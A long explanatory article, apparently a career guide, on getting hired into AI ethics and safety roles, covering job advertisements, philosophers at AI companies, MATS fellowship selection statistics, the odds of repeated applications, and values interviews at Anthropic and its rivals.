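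The count of 847 comes from data, and the pay ranges presumably do too, although Donig doesn't say how many advertisements gave a salary or how many jobs fell into each type. The signs of influence are her own judgement, which draws on her research into Salesforce, Microsoft and IBM. These companies have published white papers about their methods, and companies tend to describe themselves favourably.

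An advertisement cannot show whether engineers will ignore the person hired. To check the signs, someone would have to sort advertisements by them, then ask the people hired which decisions they had changed a year or two after starting. Nobody seems to have done this. The signs are still useful for deciding what to ask an employer.

Donig treats it as a warning sign when a job requires no technical skills. That sign looks doubtful at a frontier AI company, where some philosophers help decide how the models behave.

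### The philosophers

Press reports in 2026 described a rush by AI companies to hire philosophers. An article in The Economist prompted much of the coverage. It claimed that some students receive offers before they graduate, according to the University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026). The University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying the company had "just hired a whole bunch of" philosophers. No company appears to have published how many it has hired.

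The closest thing to a count is a list from the philosophy news site Daily Nous, *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026). By July, it had named five people at Anthropic (Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein, Jackson Kernion and Harvey Lederman, who was about to join) and five at Google DeepMind (Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas). The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* adds Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind.

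The list is incomplete, and readers added more names in the comments. It also includes people such as Askell who joined years before 2026. Even if the true numbers were three times as high, philosophers would make up well under 1% of the staff at either company.

The Week also reports a much higher figure from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who claimed that the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed the rules for ChatGPT. The Daily Nous list includes nobody currently at OpenAI, so he may have meant people the company consulted.

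Much of the work concerns how a model should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he would help design the character and constitution of Claude, Anthropic's model. The constitution describes the values and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude. Lederman said he would work on "alignment and character".

Other philosophers study whether AI systems could be conscious or have welfare. Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have hired experts in philosophy, psychology and ethics to study these questions.

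Demand may shift towards people who know about rules. Benjamin Sutherland, who wrote the Economist article, told NPR in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026) that he expects more deontological systems, which follow rules about right and wrong whatever the outcome. He argued that laws work this way and that the models will have to comply with them.

Some of the work is casual. The philosopher Samuel Elgin described light consultancy for AI firms in the comments on Daily Nous. He gives a program a moral dilemma, presses it on the weak points in its argument and writes up how well it reasoned, all without programming. Another commenter does the same kind of work.

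These jobs don't replace the ones Donig saw becoming scarcer. A philosopher who works on Claude's character improves the product, whereas an algorithmic auditor may have to report that the product treats people unfairly.

Critics doubt the companies' motives and the conditions of the work. Edward Harcourt, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told Wired that he sees "a big risk of ethics-washing", according to Moneywise. Daniel Fogal, a bioethicist at New York University, said the best philosophy tends to happen slowly and not in response to market demand. Oisín Keohane of the University of Dundee took a more balanced view in an interview summarised in the university's *From Dundee to Claude's constitution* (2026). He said anyone who sells philosophy as a guarantee of ethical AI is overselling it, but also pointed to Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use Claude for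 mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

### Unemployment among philosophy graduates

Reports on this hiring often add that philosophy graduates have lower unemployment than computer science graduates. The Economist, as quoted by Northeastern University, gives rates of 5.1% for philosophy and 7% for computer science. These match the table that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York released in February 2026, as reproduced by Techstrong IT. The figures are for 2024 and cover graduates aged 22 to 27.

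| Degree subject | Unemployment | Underemployment | Median early-career pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy | 5.1% | 47.1% | $52,000 |
| Computer science | 7.0% | 19.1% | $87,000 |
| All subjects | 4.2% | 39.4% | $58,000 |

The New York Fed counts graduates as underemployed if they work in a job that does not typically require a degree. Philosophy graduates did worse than the average graduate on all three measures. If the underemployment rate is a share of those in work, about 95 of every 100 philosophy graduates in the labour force had a job, and about 50 had one that typically required a degree. For computer science, the figures are about 93 and 75.

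*Why you should quit the coding job and retrain as a philosopher* (Humphreys, 2026) appeared with a summary line saying that philosophy graduates are "more likely to have jobs". A low unemployment rate does not show this, because the rate leaves out people who are not looking for work, including most full-time students, and many philosophy graduates go on to further study. If 30 out of 100 graduates are in graduate school and 4 of the other 70 cannot find work, the group's unemployment rate is 5.7%, although only 66 of the 100 have jobs.

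The unemployment rate for recent philosophy graduates also fluctuates. It was 9.1% in the February 2023 release, according to Statista's *Unemployment rate of recent college graduates in the United States* (2023). Two years later it was 3.2%, compared with 6.1% for computer science, as Shibu (2025) reported in *These Are the College Majors With the Lowest Unemployment Rates*. The pandemic may have raised the first figure, and the survey probably reaches few recent philosophy graduates because the subject is small.

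In *News*, published in the magazine Philosophy Now, Steinbauer (2026) attributed the 5.1% to "strong demand for their skills". The table can't show that, because it describes 2024, before most of the reported hiring, and a few dozen jobs at AI companies would not move a national rate. The columns for underemployment and pay are more useful to a student choosing between the two subjects.

### Jobs that lead into the field

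Few people start in a dedicated ethics job. One commenter on the Daily Nous list, who was about to finish a doctorate in AI ethics and governance, found that most openings at AI firms required hands-on programming. Geoff Keeling, who has a doctorate in philosophy and works on AI welfare at Google, writes in *Career Advice* that research posts devoted to ethics or social science are rare. He warns that a doctorate is nowhere near enough for a research post without a strong publication record.

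Keeling recommends moving in steps. A programmer who wants to work on fairness in machine learning might first join a trust and safety team as a software engineer, then use that experience to apply to a fairness team. One of his collaborators was a program manager who began running ethics workshops for engineers and moved from that into a research job. Keeling admits that his advice suffers from survivorship bias, since people who took the same steps without finding such a job rarely write career guides.

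A few employers train beginners. In *The Responsible Tech Skills Paradox*, Donig mentions a large technology company that advertised for a "Responsible AI Associate" under a scheme that gives recent graduates six months of training. She also describes an IBM programme that brings people from law, policy and academia into its AI ethics team for a year.

Keeling suggests browsing the job boards of 80,000 Hours and All Tech Is Human to learn which roles exist and what skills they need. Based on the postings data, applicants may find more roles if they search for "AI governance", "model risk" and "trust and safety" as well as "ethics", and include banks and insurers along with AI companies. Applicants who consider only frontier AI companies will have far fewer openings to choose from.

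### Reading two advertisements

In the same article, Donig quotes the requirements of several real job postings from 2025 without naming the employers. Two of them show that a job title can be a poor guide to the work.

A major technology company wanted a "Junior AI Ethics Specialist" with three to five years' experience of AI governance frameworks. The applicant also had to know how to detect algorithmic bias, comply with the EU AI Act and the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), and manage stakeholders across departments. None of these requirements involves moral reasoning. Half of them concern rules and governance, and in Donig's scheme an explicit mention of regulations is a sign of a compliance job. A data protection officer who knows some statistics would be a good candidate, but a philosopher hoping to influence what the company builds would probably find the work disappointing.

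The experience requirement makes little sense for a junior post. The AI Act only entered into force in August 2024, so nobody could have spent three years applying it. But the GDPR has applied since 2018, and someone with a background in privacy could reasonably count those years. It would help to explain the connection in the application, since a recruiter checking line by line against the posting may miss it.

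The requirements don't cover who the specialist would report to or what happens if a product fails a bias test the week before launch. An applicant could ask the recruiter about both before spending a weekend on a work test.

The compliance posting, for an "Associate AI Governance Analyst", asked for at least two years' experience implementing responsible AI programmes, skills in Python and R for bias testing, knowledge of enterprise risk management, and experience briefing top executives on AI ethics. The analyst would probably run bias tests as well as file reports, so somebody who cares about unfair models might do more about them in this job than in the one with "ethics" in its title.

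Programming is also the easiest required skill to demonstrate without having held such a job. An applicant can test a public dataset for bias and publish the code with a two-page account of the results. Donig describes a career changer who used a case study like this in interviews. Briefing executives is an odd requirement for an associate. It could mean that the analyst's findings reach the top of the company, or that someone copied the line from a more senior posting. An insurance risk analyst who programs and has reviewed AI systems might meet every requirement except briefing executives. Donig advises people to apply if they meet 70% to 80% of the requirements and can explain what else they would bring.

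Some lists are too long for that rule to help. Another employer wanted an "AI Ethics Program Manager" with a doctorate in philosophy or computer science, at least five years of implementing AI safety frameworks, and experience managing teams of 20 or more. The candidate also had to be fluent in developing machine learning models and have a background in drafting legislation. Donig calls this a fantasy that combines three careers. Such an employer may want one person to do the work of a team, or may not know what it needs. Anyone who gets an interview could ask which of those tasks would fill the first six months.

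## Getting selected for safety roles

Most employers in AI safety want people who worry about AI, but they reject nearly everyone who applies. The most detailed public figures come from MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety. For its summer 2026 programme, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers. MATS says its only goal is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, so it probably didn't reject the other 2,077 for caring about those risks.

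A place at MATS can lead to a job at a frontier AI company. MATS offered fellows twelve weeks of research in Berkeley, London or online, with a $15,000 stipend, housing and a mentor. Its mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among other places. Competition has risen quickly. Three cohorts earlier, only 878 people had completed an application, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*.

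The selection figures come from a website of 31 short analyses, dated 10 May 2026, that names no author or publisher. MATS (2026) almost certainly produced it, because the analyses use mentors' private ratings of fellows and one page calls a step in the work "Sanyu-side". A MATS staff page, *Sanyu Rajakumar*, lists him as the person who runs the application process. The site's commentary sometimes contradicts its own tables. For example, it links references from government bodies to lower success, but the table beside it shows higher success. The figures below therefore follow the tables.

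### How MATS chose its fellows

In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and picked research tracks, such as empirical research (mostly experiments on AI models) or policy and strategy. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short. In the second stage, a language model graded the remaining applications against a rubric, which eliminated more people than any other step. Those who remained applied to particular mentors or groups of mentors, called streams. The streams evaluated some of them further, usually with a work test or an interview, and made ranked shortlists. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

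| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Taken further by at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Shortlisted by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS says in its summary that about 600 people advanced to the last stage, but that figure is for the empirical track, where the table lists 638.

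The second stage matters most to people who come from outside technical safety research. On the empirical track, each applicant got a single score:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical execution mark came from machine learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. Relevance was 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they were interested in, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant.

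MATS used a scale from 0 to 4, which this example converts to a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose two applicants both earn 80 for research skills, 60 for technical execution and 80 for soft skills. The first has directly relevant experience and scores 40 + 21 + 12 = 73. The second has distant experience and scores 24 + 21 + 12 = 57. With adjacent experience, the second applicant would score 67. An ethicist could easily have distant experience and lose 16 points without anyone judging their views. Even a perfect 100 for technical execution would only raise their score from 57 to 71.

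A gap that size can lower an applicant's chances of being shortlisted. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides the empirical applicants into fifths by score. Streams shortlisted 28.7% of the top fifth, 8.4% of the second and no more than 3% of any other.

MATS set the weights by judgement. In *Are the composite weights right?*, it later compared them with the streams' choices and found that research skills deserved slightly more weight and machine learning engineering deserved none. The relevance discounts were close to the best available. Mentors evidently prefer people who have already done similar work, although this doesn't show that such people go on to do better research.

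Many ethicists would apply to the policy or governance tracks instead. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* explains that the score for these tracks replaced technical execution with analytical communication and discounted research skills for both policy relevance and technical relevance. Those tracks were no easier to get into. Of the 445 people who chose policy and strategy, 17 received offers (3.8%), compared with 107 of 1,683 on the empirical track (6.4%). Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 17 may have got in through another one.

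Views did play a part elsewhere. MATS asked applicants to rank a list of AI risks and scored each ranking out of 100 for how closely it matched a reference order. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, streams shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The answers may not have caused this difference, because people who know the safety literature well probably rank the risks in the expected order and also propose better projects. But the analysis recommends keeping the question as an easy way to screen applicants. Someone who ranked biased lending above loss of control would presumably score low, and would have some reason to say that MATS welcomes only certain concerns about AI.

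In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation also did better, reaching a shortlist 19.6% of the time, compared with 7.2% for those without one. People with such referees have usually worked in the field already, which would help them anyway. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that, among 86 fellows from the previous cohort, those with safety referees later earned slightly higher ratings from their mentors. In a smaller group of 59, information about referees did not improve predictions based on reviewers' scores.

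The whole process is noisy. Across three earlier cohorts, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that the information in applications accounted for between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. A coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to how well they did afterwards. Both results cover only people who won a place, whose applications were fairly similar, and this makes any relationship look weaker. Still, a rejection from MATS is weak evidence of how good a researcher someone would be.

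Applying can also take a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an application to an earlier MATS cohort, including 13 on questions for particular streams. They reached one work test and received no offer.

### What employers look for

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. They were mainly short of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each supervisor can mentor only a few juniors properly, so an organisation with money to hire may still hold back. It also prefers people who can work almost alone from the start.

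These employers put most weight on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a trusted colleague who has, because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision. This matters more to them than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". A philosopher or sociologist may have excellent referees whom nobody in AI safety has heard of.

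Teichman also found that frontier AI companies separate safety research from production safety work. Production work means building safeguards into the models customers use without making those models worse at other things. Outsiders can't practise it, and the companies fill most of these jobs with engineers they already employ. This favours the kind of stepwise move that Keeling recommends, although an engineer with ethical concerns who made it might spend the first years building the models they worry about.

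These findings are Teichman's synthesis of impressions from organisations that MATS chose, and few of the interviews were about governance. MATS also has an interest in saying that references matter, because its mentors supply them. But BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a similar demand for people who can lead work independently and who care about AI risk. BlueDot has an interest too, since it recommends its own introductory course as a way to show motivation.

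Barnes's (2025) survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, sounds more encouraging. Employers struggled to find potential chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. One to three years of general policy experience could be enough for a policy role. Several respondents thought that talented people, or those with a few years of relevant experience, could get hired after a short course or fellowship, except in technical research. Teichman's interviews dealt mainly with technical work, so that exception removes much of the conflict between the two sources. Barnes doesn't say how many of the 38 gave each answer.

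Experienced people from other fields often find the hiring process baffling. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with professionals trying to move into the field. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects job. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Five people on the hiring side described values questions that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. Most of the professionals had volunteered after reading an earlier article on the problem, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated candidates.

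At least one frontier AI company's safety team explicitly requires applicants to be concerned about AI. In a 2026 call for applicants, Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team asked for people who believe that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) may come soon and could threaten humanity's existence. The team also said that it generally prefers producing evidence to advocacy and wanted candidates who like that approach, so an experienced campaigner who shares its fears might still seem a poor fit.

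The team asks applicants to write, bluntly, one paragraph on why they would be good at the job and one on why they want it. A person reads both alongside the CV. Applicants without a record of work on extreme risks should also explain there why they want to change direction. The next stage is a short screening interview. A fairly small number of candidates then have about four longer interviews, followed by final conversations to match people with teams. Candidates may use AI coding agents in every engineering interview, and the team expects that most who refuse to use them will fail. The process usually takes at least a couple of months.

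### Openings for beginners

On 17 June 2026 the website AIS Hiring Snapshot collected all 69 openings that eight AI safety organisations listed in their public hiring systems. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) classes 6% of them, about four jobs, as open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The early-career share was almost the same at Anthropic, which the site counted separately because most of its jobs are not in safety.

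A job counted as open to beginners if its title contained a word such as "intern" or "junior", or if the advertisement asked for no more than two years' experience. But only 11 of the 69 advertisements gave a number of years (AIS Hiring Snapshot, *Method & limitations*, 2026), and many titles, such as "research engineer", didn't indicate seniority. Some of those jobs may be open to a talented beginner, so the 6% figure could be too low. It could also be too high, because employers fill some senior posts without advertising them.

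The sample is also small and comes from one day. More than a third of the openings were at one company, Goodfire, according to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026), and the count left out Redwood Research and GovAI because their job pages were harder to collect automatically. The general picture matches 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), which found few entry-level jobs on the organisation's own job board and advised beginners to gain experience elsewhere first.

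### Where fellows go

Fellowships are one way to get that experience. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its former fellows and received 123 replies. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. In every cohort that MATS tabulated, at least 83% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation.

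People chose whether to answer, and former fellows who now work outside AI safety have less reason to. MATS has had 446 fellows, and little more than a quarter of them replied. If 90% of those who replied work in AI safety but only half of the rest do, the share among all fellows is about 61%.

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a study of more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, found a similar rate across the programmes, and most of those who stayed in the field worked for non-profits. About one in nine had gone on to another fellowship. The study covers only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field may well drop it from their profiles. Its figures, which it treats as a rough guide, also come from AI tools and quick personal judgements about which jobs count as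 AI safety.

Companies' own fellowships may offer a more direct route. Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows joined the company full-time to work on safety. The fellowship OpenAI began in September 2026 looks unusually promising for people from AI ethics, because its priority areas include ethics and privacy as well as safety evaluation.

These figures don't show how much difference a fellowship makes, because people who can win one of 126 places among 2,203 applicants might have found safety jobs anyway. A fairer test would compare the fellows' careers with those of the 63 people who were shortlisted by streams in 2026 but ended up on the waiting list. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

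### How the odds add up

Suppose that each application has a 1% chance of producing an offer. For some jobs this is generous: with 670 applicants for one post, the average chance is about 0.15%. Each application then has a 99% chance of failing, and if the results are independent, the chance of at least one offer from n applications is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each application independently has a 1% chance of success, a candidate would need 69 applications for a 50% chance of at least one success and 230 for a 90% chance. Applying for all four entry-level jobs in the June snapshot would give a candidate about a 4% chance.

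One person's applications aren't independent, because they send the same CV and list the same referees to employers who want similar things. A rejection is therefore evidence that the next application is less likely to succeed. If one person in five has a 4% chance per application and the other four have 0.25% each, the average is still 1%, but repeated applications help the group much less than if everyone had a 1% chance.

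| Applications | Everyone has a 1% chance each time | Average for the mixed group | Those with a 0.25% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.7% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 26.8% | 11.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 37.4% | 22.1% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 51.5% | 39.4% |

In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead the safety organisation Apollo Research, recalls estimating his chances of a job offer in 2022. He gave himself between 5% and 20% at each of five or six employers, and about 50% overall. He reached the final stage at several of them but got no offer. He later concluded that the people who got the jobs were clearly better suited to them, which suggests that his rejections had a common cause, although a single failure at even odds doesn't prove his estimate wrong.

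In the mixed group, a person who has failed 50 times has less than a 4% chance of being one of the stronger candidates, down from 20% at the start. They would probably gain more by changing what employers see than by sending another 50 applications. Hobbhahn, who has since run hiring rounds himself, says a published project similar to the job's work can make a huge difference between two candidates with similar degrees, even if the project took only three months.

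## Answering questions about values

Anthropic tests candidates' motives as well as their skills. Axios' *Scoop*, published in August 2026, reported that every candidate has a culture interview with a specially nominated employee. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up on AI because of the dangers and its shares became worthless as a result. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it.

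These details come from people Axios did not name, including an applicant who feared losing future job opportunities, and from posts on Blind, where people discuss their employers anonymously. Some applicants remember being asked about a stock crash, while others remember a broader question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee told Axios that interviewers get suggested questions but no full script, which could explain the difference.

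The sources also disagree about when the stock question began. Two former employees said the hiring process had not previously included it, but posts on Blind suggest interviewers were asking it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said the company has had a culture interview "since day one". All of these accounts could be true if Anthropic added the question to an existing interview after the two employees left. The company may have wanted to find out which candidates were coming for the money. One of Axios' sources said Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

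Anthropic almost certainly screens applicants for their motives. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company calls its mission "the final arbiter in our decisions" and tells applicants for non-technical jobs that it wants to understand what draws them to the work. According to Design Gurus' *What Is the Anthropic Interview Process Like?*, the application form also asks why applicants want to work there and says that great answers are often 200 to 400 words long.

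A poor culture interview can outweigh good technical results. Exponent's *Anthropic Culture Guide* reports that recruiters warn candidates about this, and The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* says that applicants who fail the culture interview have almost no chance of being hired. Exponent and Design Gurus both sell interview preparation, so they benefit if the process sounds daunting. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many people fail the interview or how it scores them. The company gives no feedback on interviews, so rejected applicants can't easily find out what went wrong, but they can normally reapply after 12 months.

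Anthropic looks for other qualities besides ethical conviction. *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding product Claude Code, also values humility. An applicant with strong principles could therefore fail by seeming self-righteous.

### Amodei's request to new hires

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Dario Amodei writes that many people who accept a job at Anthropic choose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

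*Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) quotes Amodei telling a 2024 conference that he asks recruits to explain their reasons to the competitor in writing. He said that after about five of these documents, the other company gets "really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

If he is right, ethics-minded applicants with several offers have some influence over the industry before they start work. But the evidence is his own recollection, and he names neither the companies nor the practices. A rival might also have adopted the same practice because of a new law or customer pressure. He makes the request after the person has accepted, so it isn't a test, but new employees do learn from it which reasons for joining their chief executive likes to hear.

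### What the other companies say they want

OpenAI began testing a "mission interview" in October 2026, starting with candidates for marketing and human resources. *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the interviewer comes from a different team and tries to gauge the candidate's judgement and ability to weigh trade-offs. An OpenAI representative told Forlini that there is no right answer and that the company welcomes scepticism and disagreement. OpenAI had roughly 8,000 employees by then and was advertising 830 jobs. Forlini sees the interview as part of an effort to assess candidates consistently. The interview is too new for anyone to know how sceptics fare.

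In *How to Stand Out to OpenAI Recruiters*, OpenAI (2025) tells applicants to prepare a thoughtful answer to "Why OpenAI?" and says that building responsible AI takes people who are curious about "the ethical implications of their work". The rest of the page is mostly about initiative, clear communication and getting things done. OpenAI also recommends that candidates read its charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018.

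Google DeepMind's *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity* says the company wants people who share its drive to build AI "safely and responsibly". The company's interview guide tells candidates to think about how the mission resonates with them personally. Employees may refer only people whose work and alignment with the company's values they can vouch for. Google DeepMind says it assesses everyone on clearly defined criteria, but the guide doesn't list them. There seems to be no public account of a separate values interview there. Candidates sign a non-disclosure agreement before interviewing, which may make them reluctant to describe what happened. One safety team at the company openly required concern about extreme risks in its call for applicants.

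On its hiring page, Meta says it appreciates people who are "passionate about making a positive impact". The page doesn't mention AI safety or ethics, but it covers the whole company, including jobs that don't involve AI models. Forlini reports that Meta has its own version of a mission interview but doesn't say what questions candidates get.

xAI, which Elon Musk merged with his rocket company SpaceX in 2026, says the least about values. According to xAI's *Build AI that advances humanity*, applicants submit a "statement of exceptional work" and then have a screening interview followed by technical ones. The company says it wants an exceptional "mindset" but doesn't define it. The closest thing to a definition may be in xAI's *Exceptional Designer* (2026), a job advertisement that stresses curiosity, initiative and work ethic. Exponent's *xAI interview process* says that the first call,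 with an engineer, doesn't go deep on values. It also describes a candidate for a platform job whom xAI redirected to its safety team because their experience was a better fit there. So at least once, xAI seems to have considered someone for safety work because of skills rather than conviction.

Musk's opinion of an applicant may matter more than anything on the website. He now reads applications himself, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Is Now Reading All SpaceX Job Applications Himself*. His reaction to applications that express worry about AI is unknown.

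### Why interviewers may prefer people like themselves

Even a company with written values may leave interviewers to decide who shares them. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite US banks, law firms and consultancies, and observed recruitment inside one firm. More than half ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion at the interview stage. By fit they largely meant similarity to themselves in hobbies, experiences and manner. They wanted colleagues they would enjoy being around during long hours, and many felt more excited about candidates who resembled them.

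The firms Rivera studied mostly recruited students from prestigious universities, and their interviewers were not trying to measure moral commitment. A shared interest such as squash is less likely to decide the result of an interview with defined questions about ethics. But interviewers could still favour applicants who share their vocabulary. An interviewer who has spent years in AI safety may find an applicant thoughtful partly because they have read the same blogs. Hiring staff at safety organisations have described the same problem. Anthropic's loosely scripted interviews seem more exposed to this bias than interviews in which every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a written scale.

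In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that people are attracted to organisations that seem to suit them, that organisations select people who seem to fit, and that people who turn out not to fit tend to leave. In this attraction-selection-attrition model, each step narrows the range of people in the organisation, so its members become more alike over time even if nobody intends it.

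Schneider and three colleagues tested part of the model in 1998 with personality data on about 13,000 managers from 142 organisations. Managers' personalities differed between organisations by more than chance would explain, as the model predicts. The study couldn't identify which of the model's three steps was responsible, and it measured personality rather than ethical beliefs.

Anthropic offers at least some examples of attraction. Carlsmith, the philosopher who joined in 2025 to work on Claude's character, had spent years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy examining hypotheses he summarises as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". A company founded on similar fears was an obvious place for him to go. Someone who finds those fears far-fetched is less likely to apply, less likely to do well in a culture interview and perhaps more likely to leave.

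Anthropic has grown so fast that it can hardly have found thousands of people who share its founders' outlook, and Amodei's reported doubts about newer employees suggest that it hasn't. It also seems to want some disagreement. A reporter told Bloomberg television that its interviewers look for people who think differently and push back, and The Decoder says that candidates should be ready to think critically about the company. But people hired this way could still all agree that building frontier models is right. Schneider thought that too much similarity made an organisation slow to notice changes in its environment. Anthropic's staff might likewise be slow to notice if the original argument for building the models stopped being true.

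### The penalty for mentioning money

Rellie Derfler-Rozin and Marko Pitesa (2020) coined the term "motivation purity bias" for a mistake people make when choosing between candidates. In their experiments, evaluators who saw a candidate express interest in pay or other external rewards judged that the candidate cared less about the work itself, and became less willing to hire them. The evaluators behaved as though the two motives competed, although people can easily have both.

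Anthropic's question about its stock could trigger this bias because it makes candidates talk about money. Axios quoted a Blind user who said they had told the interviewer that they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do the most good while building a sustainable business. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," the user added. The user was guessing at the interviewer's reaction, and Axios doesn't report whether they got the job. But a candidate can be disappointed at losing a large part of their pay and still think the company made the right decision.

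The question may also be easier to answer for people who already have money. An engineer who made a fortune at a previous start-up can face the prospect of worthless shares more calmly than one who supports two parents, even if both would vote to stop. If interviewers mistake calmness for commitment, they will favour the richer candidate.

Anthropic reduces the risk by not negotiating pay, so candidates don't need to bargain in front of people who are judging their motives. The experiments are a limited guide here because they tested what happens when candidates show an interest in rewards, whereas Anthropic's interviewers raise the subject themselves and may make allowances for a frank answer.

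### Four invented applicants

Four hypothetical candidates with equal technical scores reach the culture interview at Anthropic. An engineer thinks companies should build advanced AI, but carefully. A mathematician wants all development of more powerful models to stop. A designer worries about biased systems and the treatment of workers, and rarely thinks about human extinction. A product manager has no strong views on AI but has prepared thoroughly.

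The engineer can answer these questions most easily. One of Anthropic's stated values is to "hold light and shade", meaning that staff should take both the dangers and the benefits of AI seriously, as the engineer already does. The engineer's views would also suit OpenAI's stated mission and Google DeepMind's aim to build "safely and responsibly", though they might never come up at xAI.

The stock question is easy for the mathematician, since she would be delighted if Anthropic stopped. She will find it harder to explain why she wants to work there. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants it to slow down and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. She could give a coherent answer if she wants governments to halt every company at once and hopes to make models less dangerous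 until they do. If she thinks that Anthropic should stop tomorrow whatever its rivals do, she will struggle to explain her application. The experiments on moral rebels suggest that she may also irritate the interviewer. OpenAI says it welcomes disagreement, but it doesn't yet use its mission interview for research jobs.

The designer's chances depend more on who interviews her. Anthropic defines its "users" to include anyone affected by its technology, which helps her connect her concerns to the company's. The moral quandary question has no set subject, so she could describe the time she refused to work on software that timed warehouse workers' toilet breaks. But the stock question involves a danger grave enough to end the company, and she may find that scenario less pressing than a model that rejects qualified job applicants. An interviewer could admire her integrity or conclude that she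 has misunderstood the mission. OpenAI's phrase "ethical implications" and Google DeepMind's "responsibly" are broad enough to include her concerns, but neither company says how much weight it would give them.

The product manager can learn the expected view in an afternoon. He might say that AI could cure diseases or cause a catastrophe, that careful companies need to be at the frontier, and that he would accept worthless shares if safety required it. He is most vulnerable when the interviewer asks him about his past. If he has never given anything up for a principle, he must either admit it or invent an example and defend it through several follow-up questions.

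Judging by its stated values, Anthropic wants applicants who fear what AI could do and still want to build it. Of the three applicants who care about ethics, only the engineer clearly holds that view. If interviewers reward fluent answers, the indifferent product manager could do better than the mathematician or the designer. No one outside the company can check whether that happens, because the interview results are private.

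### Conviction and rehearsal

Applicants now pay to prepare for these interviews. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic applicants spend an average of $4,600 on private coaching, which can include mock interviews and briefings on likely questions. The average presumably covers only those who pay for coaching, and it isn't clear who collected the figure. Aline Lerner, founder of the preparation company Interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it raises a person's salary by $200,000. With that raise, $4,600 of coaching would pay for itself within a year, before tax, if it increased the chance of an offer by 2.3 percentage points.

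Anthropic also invites candidates to practise their answers with Claude and suggests asking it for a study guide that covers AI safety concepts and typical interview questions (*How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, 2025). It bans AI help in live interviews unless it says otherwise, and tells candidates not to have Claude invent experiences for them. Because Anthropic uses Claude to develop interview questions, the same model may help write a question and prepare a candidate's answer.

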